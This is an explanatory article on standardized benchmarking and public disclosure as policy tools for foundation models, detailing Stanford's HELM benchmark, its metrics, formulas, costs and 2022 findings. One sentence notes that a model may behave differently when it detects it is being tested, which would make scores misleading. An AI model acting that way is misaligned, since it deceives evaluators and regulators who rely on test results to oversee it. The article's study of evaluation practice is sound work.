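# Standardized Evaluation and Public Reporting as Policy Tools for Foundation Models, with the HELM Benchmark

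## The argument for testing and disclosure as policy tools

Standardized evaluation and public reporting are two ways of overseeing foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Standardized evaluation means testing different models on the same items, with the same instructions and scoring. Public reporting means publishing the results and other facts about a model, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Researchers at Stanford University urged policymakers to adopt both in early 2023, and governments have since adopted parts of what they proposed. The researchers had already released a detailed set of such tests, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), in November 2022.

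### Basic terms

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of the early examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could do a passable job on many tasks that it had not been explicitly trained to do. GPT-3 is a language model, which means it takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. A prompt can be just a question, or it can include a few worked examples before the question, which researchers call few-shot prompting.

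A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In one anatomy item from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the model has to pick the term for the body's ability to keep its normal state. It scores a point for homeostasis and nothing for anabolism, catabolism or tolerance. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. *HELM Arabic* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), ranks models on tests in Arabic and includes every request sent to a model and every answer that came back. In June 2026, CRFM posted an erratum about a bug in the first version.

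Most people who use benchmark results never run a benchmark. Developers, the organisations that build models, often release a new model with a system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one for its o1 model in 2024. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), policymakers and users commonly rely on the results reported in these cards, in part because reading them takes no computing power.

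First-party evaluation, usually found in system cards, is testing by the developer itself, while third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. The third-party evaluators METR and Apollo Research examine some of the most advanced models before release, but only with the developers' consent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites complaints from evaluators that access is inconsistent and that they get days for the work when they want weeks.

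### How developers tested their models in 2022

In 2022 each developer chose its own tests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 33 prominent evaluations, most of them papers in which developers introduced their own models, and counted 405 datasets. The number used per model family ranged from none for Cohere's models and Google's LaMDA to 262 for Google's PaLM. OpenAI used 37 for GPT-3. The original papers for Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model shared no datasets, so readers could not tell from them which model did better on any task.

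HELM has 16 core scenarios, its term for uses to be tested, such as answering questions or summarizing news. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of them, or about three. Even that figure is generous, because Liang and colleagues counted any result they found, including those in later papers by other people, regardless of test conditions. Their own runs raised coverage to 96.0%. For several models, including one from Cohere and one from AI21 Labs, they knew of no earlier public results.

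When two developers used the same dataset, they often used it differently. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, the published score for T5 came after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task), while the score for GPT-3 came from prompting alone. Liang and colleagues do not accuse anyone of testing improperly, and they note that few-shot prompting was not yet popular when the T5 paper appeared. They object to the lack of a standard, which left outsiders unable to compare the published results.

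### The 2023 issue brief

Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Zhang, Tony Lee and Percy Liang made the case to policymakers in *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models*, an issue brief dated 28 February 2023 from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which includes CRFM. Three of the four had been lead authors of the HELM paper. They argued that policymakers, researchers and the public need transparency to understand AI systems and their effects, and that a common test is a concrete way to provide some of it. By then, HELM covered 34 models from 12 organisations. They presented it as public reporting on AI models in general, and especially on those that outsiders cannot freely examine and those already in wide use.

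Closed models limited what the HELM team could test. Anthropic and Microsoft let the team test theirs, but Bommasani, Liang and Lee acknowledged in *Language Models are Changing AI*, when they launched the project, that the team had no access to Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had donated credits for querying their models, and Google had given money. A third-party tester in this position can examine only the models that developers choose to open, and these may not include the ones it most needs to examine.

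The brief also called for measuring more than accuracy. A tool that flags toxic comments might do well on average and still fail to tell an offensive use of a word from a satirical one. The brief warned that such a tool could censor people from marginalized communities. An accuracy score would not reveal this, so HELM also reports measures such as fairness, toxicity and robustness (whether a model can handle typos, for example).

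The brief's takeaways include no minimum score for releasing a model and no penalty for a poor result. This fits the thinking behind HELM. Liang and colleagues hold that how to weigh one quality against another depends on the use and on the values of whoever is judging; speed may matter more on a phone than elsewhere. A single minimum score would require someone to settle those weights for everybody.

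In June 2023, three of the brief's authors, with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, asked for more from government in a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency that had requested comments on AI accountability. Stanford CRFM and Princeton CITP (2023) wanted federal investment in public evaluations. They suggested building on the AI testbeds that Congress had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, to develop. They also wanted the government to require every developer to set up a programme for outside researchers, since companies worried about competitors or intellectual property have reasons to refuse. Developers of open-source models should have to test them transparently before release. They described a useful public evaluation as one with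 a clear method, results that anyone can inspect for each model, and the individual answers used to compute those results.

They conceded that no existing evaluation had yet become a genuine standard, but held up HELM as an example to follow. HELM did not become a permanent public service. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards take no new evaluations.

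### What a government can do with a test

Support for testing and disclosure leaves open what the state should do. It can run tests or pay for them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes findings. In the United States, NIST has started a programme that tests models on previously unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text.

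A government can require developers to test by a standard method, but someone has to specify that method, and regulators have mostly held back from doing so. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how officials across jurisdictions explain why evaluation is necessary but leave the benchmarks, metrics and methods to industry. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, ties the evidence it expects to the context in which a company will use a model, and sets no fixed performance threshold. NIST went some way towards a common method in January 2026, when it released draft guidance on benchmark testing for comment. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that adoption is voluntary.

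A government can also require developers to publish test results but let them choose the tests. The precedent for this predates foundation models. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) bases its approach on the reports that social media and telecommunications companies regularly publish, which include figures on takedown requests and policy enforcement. Such a requirement demands little technical judgement from the state, but it lets developers report only the tests on which their models do well.

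Finally, a law can attach consequences to a benchmark score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which uses benchmark performance in classifying a model's risk. Models classified as having "systemic risk" are subject to additional requirements. Few laws do anything similar. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes, none of which takes effect at a defined level of capability.

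### Four claims on which the argument rests

The general argument is that testing models in the same way and publishing the results will help the people who build, buy and regulate them make better decisions. Neither the brief nor the June submission states this argument as a chain of premises, but it depends on four, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. Scores are comparable. A gap between two models comes from the models and not from the way someone tested them.
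2. The scores measure something that matters outside the test.
3. Developers or testers publish the scores, with enough detail for others to check them.
4. Someone acts on them.

How much each claim matters depends on how the evaluation is used. An official who wants to know whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon has little need to rank models. A legal threshold requires much more reliable scores, because an error can lead regulators to apply the wrong rules to a company. A rule that merely requires publication works only if someone reads the results and has a reason to respond.

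Researchers can learn a good deal about whether scores are comparable by retesting the same model under changed conditions. Liang and colleagues gave OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, the HellaSwag questions in two formats. With each possible answer in a separate prompt and no worked examples, OPT scored 79.1%, among the best results of any model. With the answers listed together, as in an exam, and five worked examples in front, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. Using one format for every model removes the most obvious unfairness, but the format that suits one model best can handicap another. In *Best Practice* (2026), government testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommend a compromise. Scoring should always be the same for all models, but whether the prompts should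 be the same depends on the purpose of the test, since a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The evidence on it here comes from reviews of what benchmarks contain and of the claims people base on them. GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, is a useful example because it is well respected and difficult; experts with doctorates get only 65% right. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score on it largely supports the claim that a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find little support for the claim that the model has a general ability to reason at graduate level, which is how some developers have presented such scores. A good score can also mislead if the test items were in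 the model's training data, a fault known as contamination, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

The evidence for disclosure comes from audits, in which researchers list facts that a developer could disclose and check which ones it has. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition added indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The pattern within the scores matters more for the argument. Companies tend to publish test results but disclose much less about their methods and about overlap between test items and training data, and an outsider cannot check a score without those facts.

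However, complete openness can make later test scores less meaningful. The Stanford team released all its prompts and the models' answers so that others could verify the results, but public test items can end up in the training data of future models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, and NIST's new programme withholds its test data from models before testing. Testers therefore have to decide how much openness to give up to keep scores meaningful.

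Laws show who has the power to respond to a bad evaluation result. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute cannot make a developer change a model, however troubling the findings. But results can also have an effect without legal power, since a buyer may pick a different model or a developer may fix a fault to avoid embarrassment. To detect these effects, researchers have to study what people did after the results came out. Such studies are hard to do well because developers constantly revise their models, for many reasons besides a poor score.

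## How HELM tests a language model

A shared test requires many small decisions, from which questions to ask to what counts as a correct answer. Liang and colleagues made these decisions for HELM's first release in 2022 and published nearly all of them. That release covers only English text. According to the software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM now also runs newer benchmarks such as GPQA and models that handle more than text.

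### Choosing what to test

Most earlier benchmark collections started from existing datasets. The HELM team first listed uses for a language model and qualities that people want in it, then chose what to test from each list. Bommasani and colleagues wanted HELM to be "a map for the world of language models", and readers can see what it leaves out by comparing the lists with the selection.

A use, or scenario, consists of a task, a domain and a language. The task is what the model has to do, such as answering questions. The domain is the kind of text involved, which the team classified by genre (such as news or fiction), by who wrote it or whom it concerns, and by when it was written. Two possible scenarios are answering questions in English about clinical notes that doctors write today and detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt. To test a model on a scenario, the team needed a dataset of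 inputs, each with one or more reference answers. Few or no datasets existed for many of the possible scenarios, such as those involving text by elderly speakers.

The team took its tasks from the subject tracks of a major 2022 conference on language processing. It first removed tasks that do not suit an English text-only model, such as translation and image captioning, and then tasks that ordinary users never see, such as sentence parsing. Six kinds of task remained, and the team chose 16 core scenarios to represent them.

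| Task | Core scenarios | Main measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Exact match or word overlap |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (regular and TREC versions) | Position of relevant passages in a ranking |
| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Overlap of word pairs with a reference summary |
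| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Exact match, ignoring case and punctuation |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Exact match, ignoring case and punctuation |
| Miscellaneous text classification | RAFT | Exact match, ignoring case and punctuation |

HELM's coverage is thinner than the table may suggest. It tests sentiment analysis with only one dataset, a set of film reviews. Liang and colleagues also tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately, because covering every combination would have cost too much. They acknowledge that this can miss important combinations, such as toxicity detection in text by marginalized groups.

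To decide what to measure, the team drew about thirty qualities from the topics on which AI conferences invite papers. It kept those that an outsider can measure by sending prompts and reading the output, without knowing how the developer built the model or where a customer will use it. Six qualities and the model's speed met this condition. The team added the energy used in training, since some developers had published figures, and grouped it with speed under efficiency. The seven metrics are therefore accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team left out privacy and security because outsiders lacked the information to test them. Their absence does not reflect their importance, and a regulator might well rank them above several of the qualities that were included.

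Besides the core scenarios, HELM has 26 more in seven targeted evaluations, which cover language, knowledge, reasoning, memorization and copyright, disinformation, bias, and toxicity. These evaluations isolate a skill or a risk and mostly have their own measures. In the copyright tests, a model receives the opening of a passage from a book, and the software measures how closely its continuation matches the original. In one disinformation test, the model writes headlines supporting a thesis such as "COVID-19 is a man-made disease", and human raters judge whether the headlines support it and sound real. The reasoning tests include school mathematics problems and questions from the US law school admission test. Of HELM's 42 scenarios, 21 had not appeared in any mainstream evaluation of language models.

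Liang and colleagues treat reporting what HELM leaves out as part of the method, along with broad coverage and uniform test conditions. They list as missing medical, financial and educational text, customer service, languages other than English, and differences by age or social class. They admit that they overlooked one task, turning data into text. They also point out that nobody can test a model whose existence its developer has not disclosed.

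A list of gaps can include only those that people have thought of, and the paper acknowledges that new technology creates uses nobody had imagined. Start-ups were already selling language models to write advertising copy, a use that no benchmark covered. The team had left conversation to a companion study, and ChatGPT came out later in the month the paper was published.

### From question to answer

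HELM stores the MMLU anatomy question about homeostasis as an input with four reference answers, one of them marked correct. A language model only continues text, so getting it to answer exam questions requires a procedure called adaptation, for which HELM uses a prompt.

The prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved questions follow, taken from a part of the dataset set aside for this purpose, each with lettered options and the letter of the right answer. One of them is about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The new question is next, with homeostasis as option D, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:".

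The software limits the model to one token (a word or a piece of a word) and sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable continuation. Only the letter D scores a point, so a model that starts to write out the correct answer instead of its letter gets 0. The software also stores the probability that the model gave to its answer, to measure calibration, and repeats the question in altered forms to measure robustness and fairness. It then averages each result over the test items. The paper gives made-up but plausible results for the anatomy questions, with 0.571 for accuracy, 0.551 for robustness, 0.524 for fairness and a calibration error of 0.221.

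The choice of the five worked examples can affect a model's score. The team picks them at random, but in classification tasks it makes sure that the most common answers are represented. Every test item in a run gets the same five. Earlier testers often drew new examples for each item, which averages out the effect of the choice, but someone who has only five examples cannot do that. To measure how much the choice matters, the team runs each test three times with different sets of examples. It uses at most 1,000 test items per scenario, and fewer than five examples when five would not fit into the text a model can read at once.

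The prompts vary by task. For news summaries, the model gets an instruction and some example articles with summaries, and may write up to 128 tokens with a little randomness. For information retrieval, a conventional search program first finds 30 passages for each query. The software then prompts the model separately for each passage, asking whether it answers the query, and ranks the passages by the probability the model assigns to "yes". For multiple-choice questions, the team normally lists all the options in one prompt, as in the anatomy example. Where the options are natural continuations of a text, their rule is to put each in its own prompt and compare the probabilities.

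The team deliberately kept the prompts simple and did not tune them for each model. They regard a prompt as something a user types, and they think developers should build models that cope with ordinary wording. They accept that more elaborate methods, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), could produce better scores and even different conclusions. HELM's approach suits a buyer who wants to know how a model will do in ordinary use. It suits an official worried about dangerous abilities less well, because a determined user would try more elaborate prompts.

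### Accuracy and calibration

In HELM, accuracy is a collective name for whatever measure of correctness is usual in each scenario. Exact match gives 1 point for an answer identical to the reference and 0 for anything else. A looser version ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. For free-form answers to questions, HELM mostly uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words:

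F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and R is the share of words in the reference that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci" and the model answers "Leonardo", P is 1, R is 1/3 and the score is 0.5.

For the regular version of the retrieval task, the score is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none of the top ten is relevant, so a model whose first relevant passage is in third place scores 1/3. For the TREC version, people graded how relevant each passage is, and a model scores higher for ranking the most relevant passages first. Summaries get a ROUGE-2 score, which measures how many two-word sequences they share with a summary written by a person.

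All of these are averages, and an average can hide poor results for a small group of users. Some also measure correctness only roughly. A good summary that uses different words from the reference summary gets a low ROUGE-2 score, and the HELM team often thought summaries were much better than their scores suggested. The measures also have different scales, so it makes little sense to average them. An F1 score of 0.6, for example, does not mean the same thing as an exact-match score of 0.6.

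Calibration is about whether a model's confidence is justified. If a model puts the probability that a comment is toxic at 0.7 for each of 1,000 comments, about 700 of them should be toxic. To measure this, the software sorts a model's answers by the probability that the model gave to each and divides them into ten bins of equal size. In each bin it compares the average probability with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

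ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the number of answers, nᵢ the number in bin i, pᵢ the average probability in that bin and aᵢ the share that are correct. Suppose there are ten answers and only two bins. In one bin the model is 90% confident on average and gets three out of five right, a gap of 0.3. In the other it is 50% confident and also gets three out of five right, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is half of 0.3 plus half of 0.1, or 0.2. (The paper's appendix prints the formula for finite data without the absolute-value bars, although its general definition has them. Without the bars, overconfidence in one bin would cancel underconfidence in another, and the result here would be 0.1.)

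A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. HELM therefore also reports a model's accuracy on the 10% of items where it is most confident, and its average accuracy as that share grows from 0% to 100%. These figures matter to anyone who plans to let a model handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. All three measures require the model's probabilities, which some models do not provide.

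### Robustness and fairness

To test robustness, the software makes an altered copy of each item. It changes the text to lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is" to "it's", tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. None of this changes the right answer. The model gets credit only for its worst result on any version of the item, including the original:

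Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is a test item, yᵢ is its reference answer, Tⱼ is one of the alterations (including no change), and m is the usual measure of accuracy. Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly as written and seven correctly in altered form, but only six correctly in both forms. Its accuracy is 0.7 on either version, and its robustness is 0.6.

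A model could pass this test by ignoring all small changes, including those that should change its answer. Other researchers had written contrast sets for two scenarios, BoolQ and IMDB, in which a slight edit reverses the correct answer, for example by turning a hostile film review into a friendly one. HELM reports results on these separately. Writing such edits takes human work, so most scenarios have none. HELM does not measure how a model performs on text that differs in kind from the test data. It also does not measure performance under deliberate attack, because finding the most damaging alteration takes many queries per item.

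HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case formula but different alterations. Some change the speaker's dialect by replacing Standard American English words with African American English equivalents. Others change the people in the text by swapping pronouns, gendered words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", or names that are more common in one racial group than in another. The software changes the reference answer to match where necessary.

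Swapping words is a crude way to imitate a dialect because it leaves the grammar unchanged. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the method to overstate unfairness more often than understate it, because it makes every substitution it can. The method also starts from text by or about one group, so it misses differences in what groups write about. HELM therefore also reports accuracy for each group when a dataset records which group a text comes from or mentions. For example, comments in CivilComments have labels for the religion, race or gender of the people they mention. The team did not combine these figures into one number because the right way to combine them depends on the application.

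Because the original item is always among the versions, a model's robustness and fairness scores cannot be higher than its accuracy. A model that gets 40% of its answers right for every group treats all groups alike, yet its fairness score is at most 0.4. A more accurate model can score higher even if it does noticeably worse for one group. The gap between a model's accuracy and fairness scores therefore comes closer to measuring equal treatment than the fairness score does.

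### Bias and toxicity

Fairness in HELM concerns whether a model's answers are right. Bias concerns what the model writes, whether right or wrong. The software counts words from fixed lists in all the text that a model produces in a scenario. For gender, there are twenty female words such as "she" and "aunt" and twenty male words such as "he" and "uncle". For race, there are lists of surnames for three groups: White, Hispanic and Asian. The software turns the counts into shares and compares them with a reference distribution in which every group gets an equal share:

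Bias = ½ Σᵢ |observed shareᵢ − reference shareᵢ|

In the paper's example, a model's output contains five male words and two female ones. The shares are 5/7 and 2/7, each 0.214 away from one half, so the bias is 0.214. The highest possible value is 0.5 for two groups and 2/3 for three.

A related measure of stereotypes counts the same words, but only in outputs that also contain a particular term, such as "mathematician". It then averages the results over a list of terms. In the example, three of the male words and one of the female words occur in sentences about mathematicians, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the bias for that term is 0.25.

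These measures leave out a lot. The race lists have no names for Black people, so the racial bias score cannot show whether a model leaves them out. The formula gives the same result whether a model writes only about men or only about women. It also doesn't measure what the model says about people, so a model that insults both sexes equally often could score as unbiased. Equal shares are not always the right standard, because an accurate summary of an article about a men's football team will contain mostly male words. Liang and colleagues say the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified, and they suggest looking for ways to separate bias in a source article from bias in the model.

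To measure toxicity, the software sends each output to Perspective API, a widely used automatic classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The toxicity score is the share of outputs for which this probability is at least 0.5.

The toxicity measure depends entirely on its classifier, Perspective API. In the paper's illustration, the classifier flags the phrase "son of an immigrant grocer", which most people would find harmless. Whether text is toxic also depends on the context and the reader, and HELM has information on neither. The team knew of newer classifiers that might have been better, but chose Perspective API because other researchers had studied it closely and its faults were well known. Others can also repeat the measurement on the published outputs with a different classifier. The choice is reasonable for a tool that others are meant to check, though it does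 not make the scores more accurate.

### Efficiency

A slightly more accurate model may not be worth ten times the money or the wait. HELM measures efficiency both in training and in use. For training, the team took developers' published figures for energy and carbon emissions where they existed, and otherwise estimated them:

Energy = number of GPUs × average power per GPU × training time × 1.1

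GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing, and the factor of 1.1 allows for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying the energy by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply gives the emissions. Meta trained its largest OPT model on 992 GPUs for 33 days. At 0.4 kilowatts per GPU, this comes to about 346 megawatt-hours and 127 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The estimate for GPT-3 is 1,287 megawatt-hours and 552 tonnes.

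For models in use, the HELM team reports two adjusted response times, because how long a user waits depends partly on how many other people are using the service and on what hardware the company has bought. "Denoised" runtime is the time on the developer's own system without delays from other traffic. "Idealized" runtime is the time the model would take on standard hardware and software, which allows a fairer comparison of the models themselves. The team calculates both from the length of the prompt and the number of tokens in the answer, since a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time.

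The idealized figure requires the model's architecture to be public, and the training estimates require details of the hardware and how long training took. AI21 Labs, for example, had disclosed too little about its models for any reliable estimate of training energy. The calculations also exclude the energy used to make the chips and the price customers pay. Liang and colleagues warn that the training figures should be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

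### Empty cells and the mean win rate

HELM measures 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are the bias and toxicity scores for HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, where the model only chooses among given answers and so produces no text of its own to examine. The other six are the calibration, robustness and fairness scores for the two summarization scenarios. If the software put spelling mistakes into a news article or swapped the names in it, nobody could say exactly how the reference summary should change, so the team did not trust measurements made that way.

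One of HELM's main departures from earlier practice is that it covers so many combinations of task and metric. Testers had usually measured toxicity, for instance, on prompts written to provoke it. HELM also measures it while the model summarizes news or answers questions, so readers can see whether a model that does a task well also avoids producing toxic text.

The result is a grid of scores for every model, which is hard to take in. To compare models, the team calculates what the paper calls the head-to-head win rate, later known as the mean win rate. For one metric and one scenario, it is the share of the other models that a given model beats. The team then averages these shares over the scenarios:

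Mean win rate = (1/S) Σₛ (models beaten in scenario s) / (M − 1)

S is the number of scenarios and M is the number of models. If a model is more accurate than 21 of the 29 other models on MMLU, its win rate on MMLU is 21/29, or 0.72. A model that ranks first in every scenario has a mean win rate of 1, and one with a mean win rate of 0.5 would beat a randomly chosen other model in a randomly chosen scenario about half the time.

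The win rate avoids averaging scores on different scales by using only the order of the models, but this discards the size of the differences between them. Every scenario has equal weight, and nine of the 16 are question answering, so a model that is good at answering questions has a large advantage. In the paper, a model "wins" whenever it has the higher number, so a high win rate for toxicity, bias or calibration error is a bad result. The team gives no win rate for efficiency because it thinks comparing speed without regard to accuracy is pointless.

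Liang and colleagues hold that the right weights for the seven metrics depend on the user, and they did not combine the metrics into one overall score. They admit that single numbers are handy, and compare them with GDP and calorie counts. They also worry that the number of results could overwhelm the people the results are meant to help.

### What the 2022 evaluation cost

The team tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Anyone could download ten of them, 17 were available only through a company's paid interface, and the other three were closed models from Anthropic and Microsoft. Over 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, the models processed about 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. Liang and colleagues put the fees for commercial models at $38,001 and the GPU time for the open ones at about 19,500 hours. Their fees for individual models add up to $43,230. The difference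 equals the sum of three of the four identical entries for Cohere's models, so the reported total seems to include that entry only once.

Either amount is small next to the cost of training a large model, which could already run to millions of dollars. A government could easily afford to repeat the exercise, but it was a strain for a university group, even with the donated credits. The team could not test all of OpenAI's models as fully as it had planned. It ranked the tests by priority so that it could drop the least important ones, and it left the commercial models out of most of its experiments on prompt wording. It also repeated each test only three times because of the cost. Liang and colleagues warn that with three repetitions and 1,000 items, some of the differences they report may not be statistically significant.

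### Caveats about prompts and training data

Some of the 30 models were not made for HELM's five-example format. The BigScience project designed T0++, an open model, to follow instructions without examples. Google did not design T5 to learn from examples or follow instructions in a prompt. A low score for either may reflect the format as much as the model. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers state how to evaluate their models. This would help, but it would also give developers some influence over their own tests.

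A company can also change a commercial model at any time without telling anyone. The team recorded the date of every query and assumed that the models stayed the same during testing, but it had no way to check. A published score for such a model describes the version that was running on certain days in 2022, which the company may since have withdrawn.

The team knew least about contamination. It counted a model as contaminated if the training data included test items or other material from the same dataset, since a model trained on similar questions is no longer learning the task from five examples. By this standard, T0++ had extensive exposure to six of the 16 core scenarios, because its developers had deliberately trained it on those datasets. OpenAI's GPT-3 models had slight exposure to six. The team knew this only because the developers had published it. AI21 Labs and Cohere had not disclosed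 their training data, so nobody outside the companies could have known whether their models were contaminated. Those models have no entries in the paper's list of known contamination, which a reader could mistake for a clean record.

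## What HELM's comparisons found, from 2022 to 2026

Nobody would choose among the 30 models in HELM's first release today, but their scores are still useful as a historical record of what people learned from testing models already in use in the same way. Stanford CRFM then replaced most of the test in stages before it stopped adding evaluations in 2026.

### The 2022 results

The most accurate model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. Liang and colleagues found that it ranked first on all nine question-answering scenarios, but its lead varied widely. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it got 62.0% right and the runner-up about 36%. On HellaSwag it led by 81.5% to 81.1%, a difference well within sampling error for 1,000 test items.

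TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, ranked second overall, and an Anthropic model a tenth of its size ranked third. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. Liang and colleagues concluded that this is an efficient way to improve a model. The conclusion is plausible, but HELM's evidence for it is weak because it comes mainly from two strong models, whose developers' data and methods differed from everyone else's in other ways.

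Larger models were also reliably more accurate than smaller ones in the same developer's family, and all ten models that won more than 55% of their comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. But size was a poor guide to accuracy across developers. The two smallest of those ten models were both in the top five. YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, won less than 25% of its comparisons, perhaps because much of its training text was in Russian.

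Nobody outside the companies that developed the three leading models could download them. On six of the nine question-answering scenarios, no open model made the top three. The best open model in a scenario was usually within five points of the best closed or paid one, but the gap was larger on the two retrieval scenarios and on those that depend most on factual knowledge, such as MMLU. Liang and colleagues thought new releases could change the gap, and they expected some of the closed models they could not test, such as PaLM, to be quite accurate. The results were awkward for regulators because outsiders were least able to examine the most capable models.

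### When accuracy was a poor guide

Accurate models generally did well on robustness and fairness too. The three scores were very strongly correlated in every scenario. On question answering, most models lost between five and ten points when the software altered the inputs. Part of the correlation comes from the formula, which caps a model's robustness and fairness scores at its accuracy. Liang and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on how they measured robustness and fairness. The fairness result still surprised them, because several earlier studies, using other measures and methods, had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

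Some of the exceptions were large, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed them. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but it fell to 38.9% when the software added typos and similar changes. On HellaSwag, Cohere's largest model scored 81.1% on the original text and about 66% after changes to dialect, names and gender. That put it behind TNLG v2, which had been slightly less accurate on the original text.

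CivilComments tests whether a model can recognize toxic comments. For comments that mention Black people, the accuracy of OPT, Meta's open model, was 51.3% on the original text and 8.8% when it also had to be right on every altered version. For comments that mention White people, the figures were 50.8% and 24.3%. Guessing would get about half of the original comments right, so OPT probably could barely do the task even before the text was altered, and small changes in wording could flip its answers.

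Another test measured how well models predict real tweets in two varieties of English. The score, in bits per byte, is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Even OPT, the best model on this test, needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, or 40% more. Models generally showed similar gaps wherever the data identified groups of speakers. Because people wrote the tweets, the result does not depend on HELM's crude method of imitating a dialect by swapping words. The gap's significance for users is harder to judge, since one set of tweets may be less predictable for reasons unrelated to dialect, such as abbreviations.

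The relationship between a model's accuracy and its calibration, or how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, varied by task. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the most accurate model, text-davinci-002, had a calibration error of 0.286.

Bias sometimes got worse as models improved. Models with higher fairness scores tended to have a less even balance of male and female words in their output. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model at 89.5%, followed by T0++ at 48.4% and TNLG v2 at 44.9%. These three were also the only models whose bias matched common social prejudices on the BBQ questions that give too little information for any answer except "unknown". All the others leaned the opposite way. The most accurate models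 also reproduced the most copyrighted text word for word. Results like these are the best argument for HELM's original design, because a ranking by accuracy alone would have hidden them.

### HELM Lite

By late 2023 the team considered its own benchmark too heavy. It renamed the original HELM Classic and released a smaller successor. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, gave a reason for each cut:

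- They dropped information retrieval because it was very expensive to run.
- They used one set of worked examples per scenario instead of three, which makes individual scores noisier, and hoped that the overall results would remain stable.
- They dropped the altered inputs, and with them the robustness and fairness scores, because these had tracked accuracy so closely.
- They dropped calibration because many newer models do not reveal their probabilities to customers.
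- They dropped the tests of text prediction, mainly for the same reason.

Dropping the altered inputs makes sense if the aim is to rank models, because a strong correlation means the ranking will hardly change. The case for dropping them is much weaker if the aim is to find faults, because a correlation across 30 models doesn't reveal the one that loses 34 points when people make typos.

Accuracy had never been a reliable substitute for calibration, but the team stopped measuring calibration because developers had chosen not to share their models' probabilities. The tweet comparison can't be run on these models either, because bits per byte is computed from those probabilities. Developers were revealing less to outside testers as their models improved.

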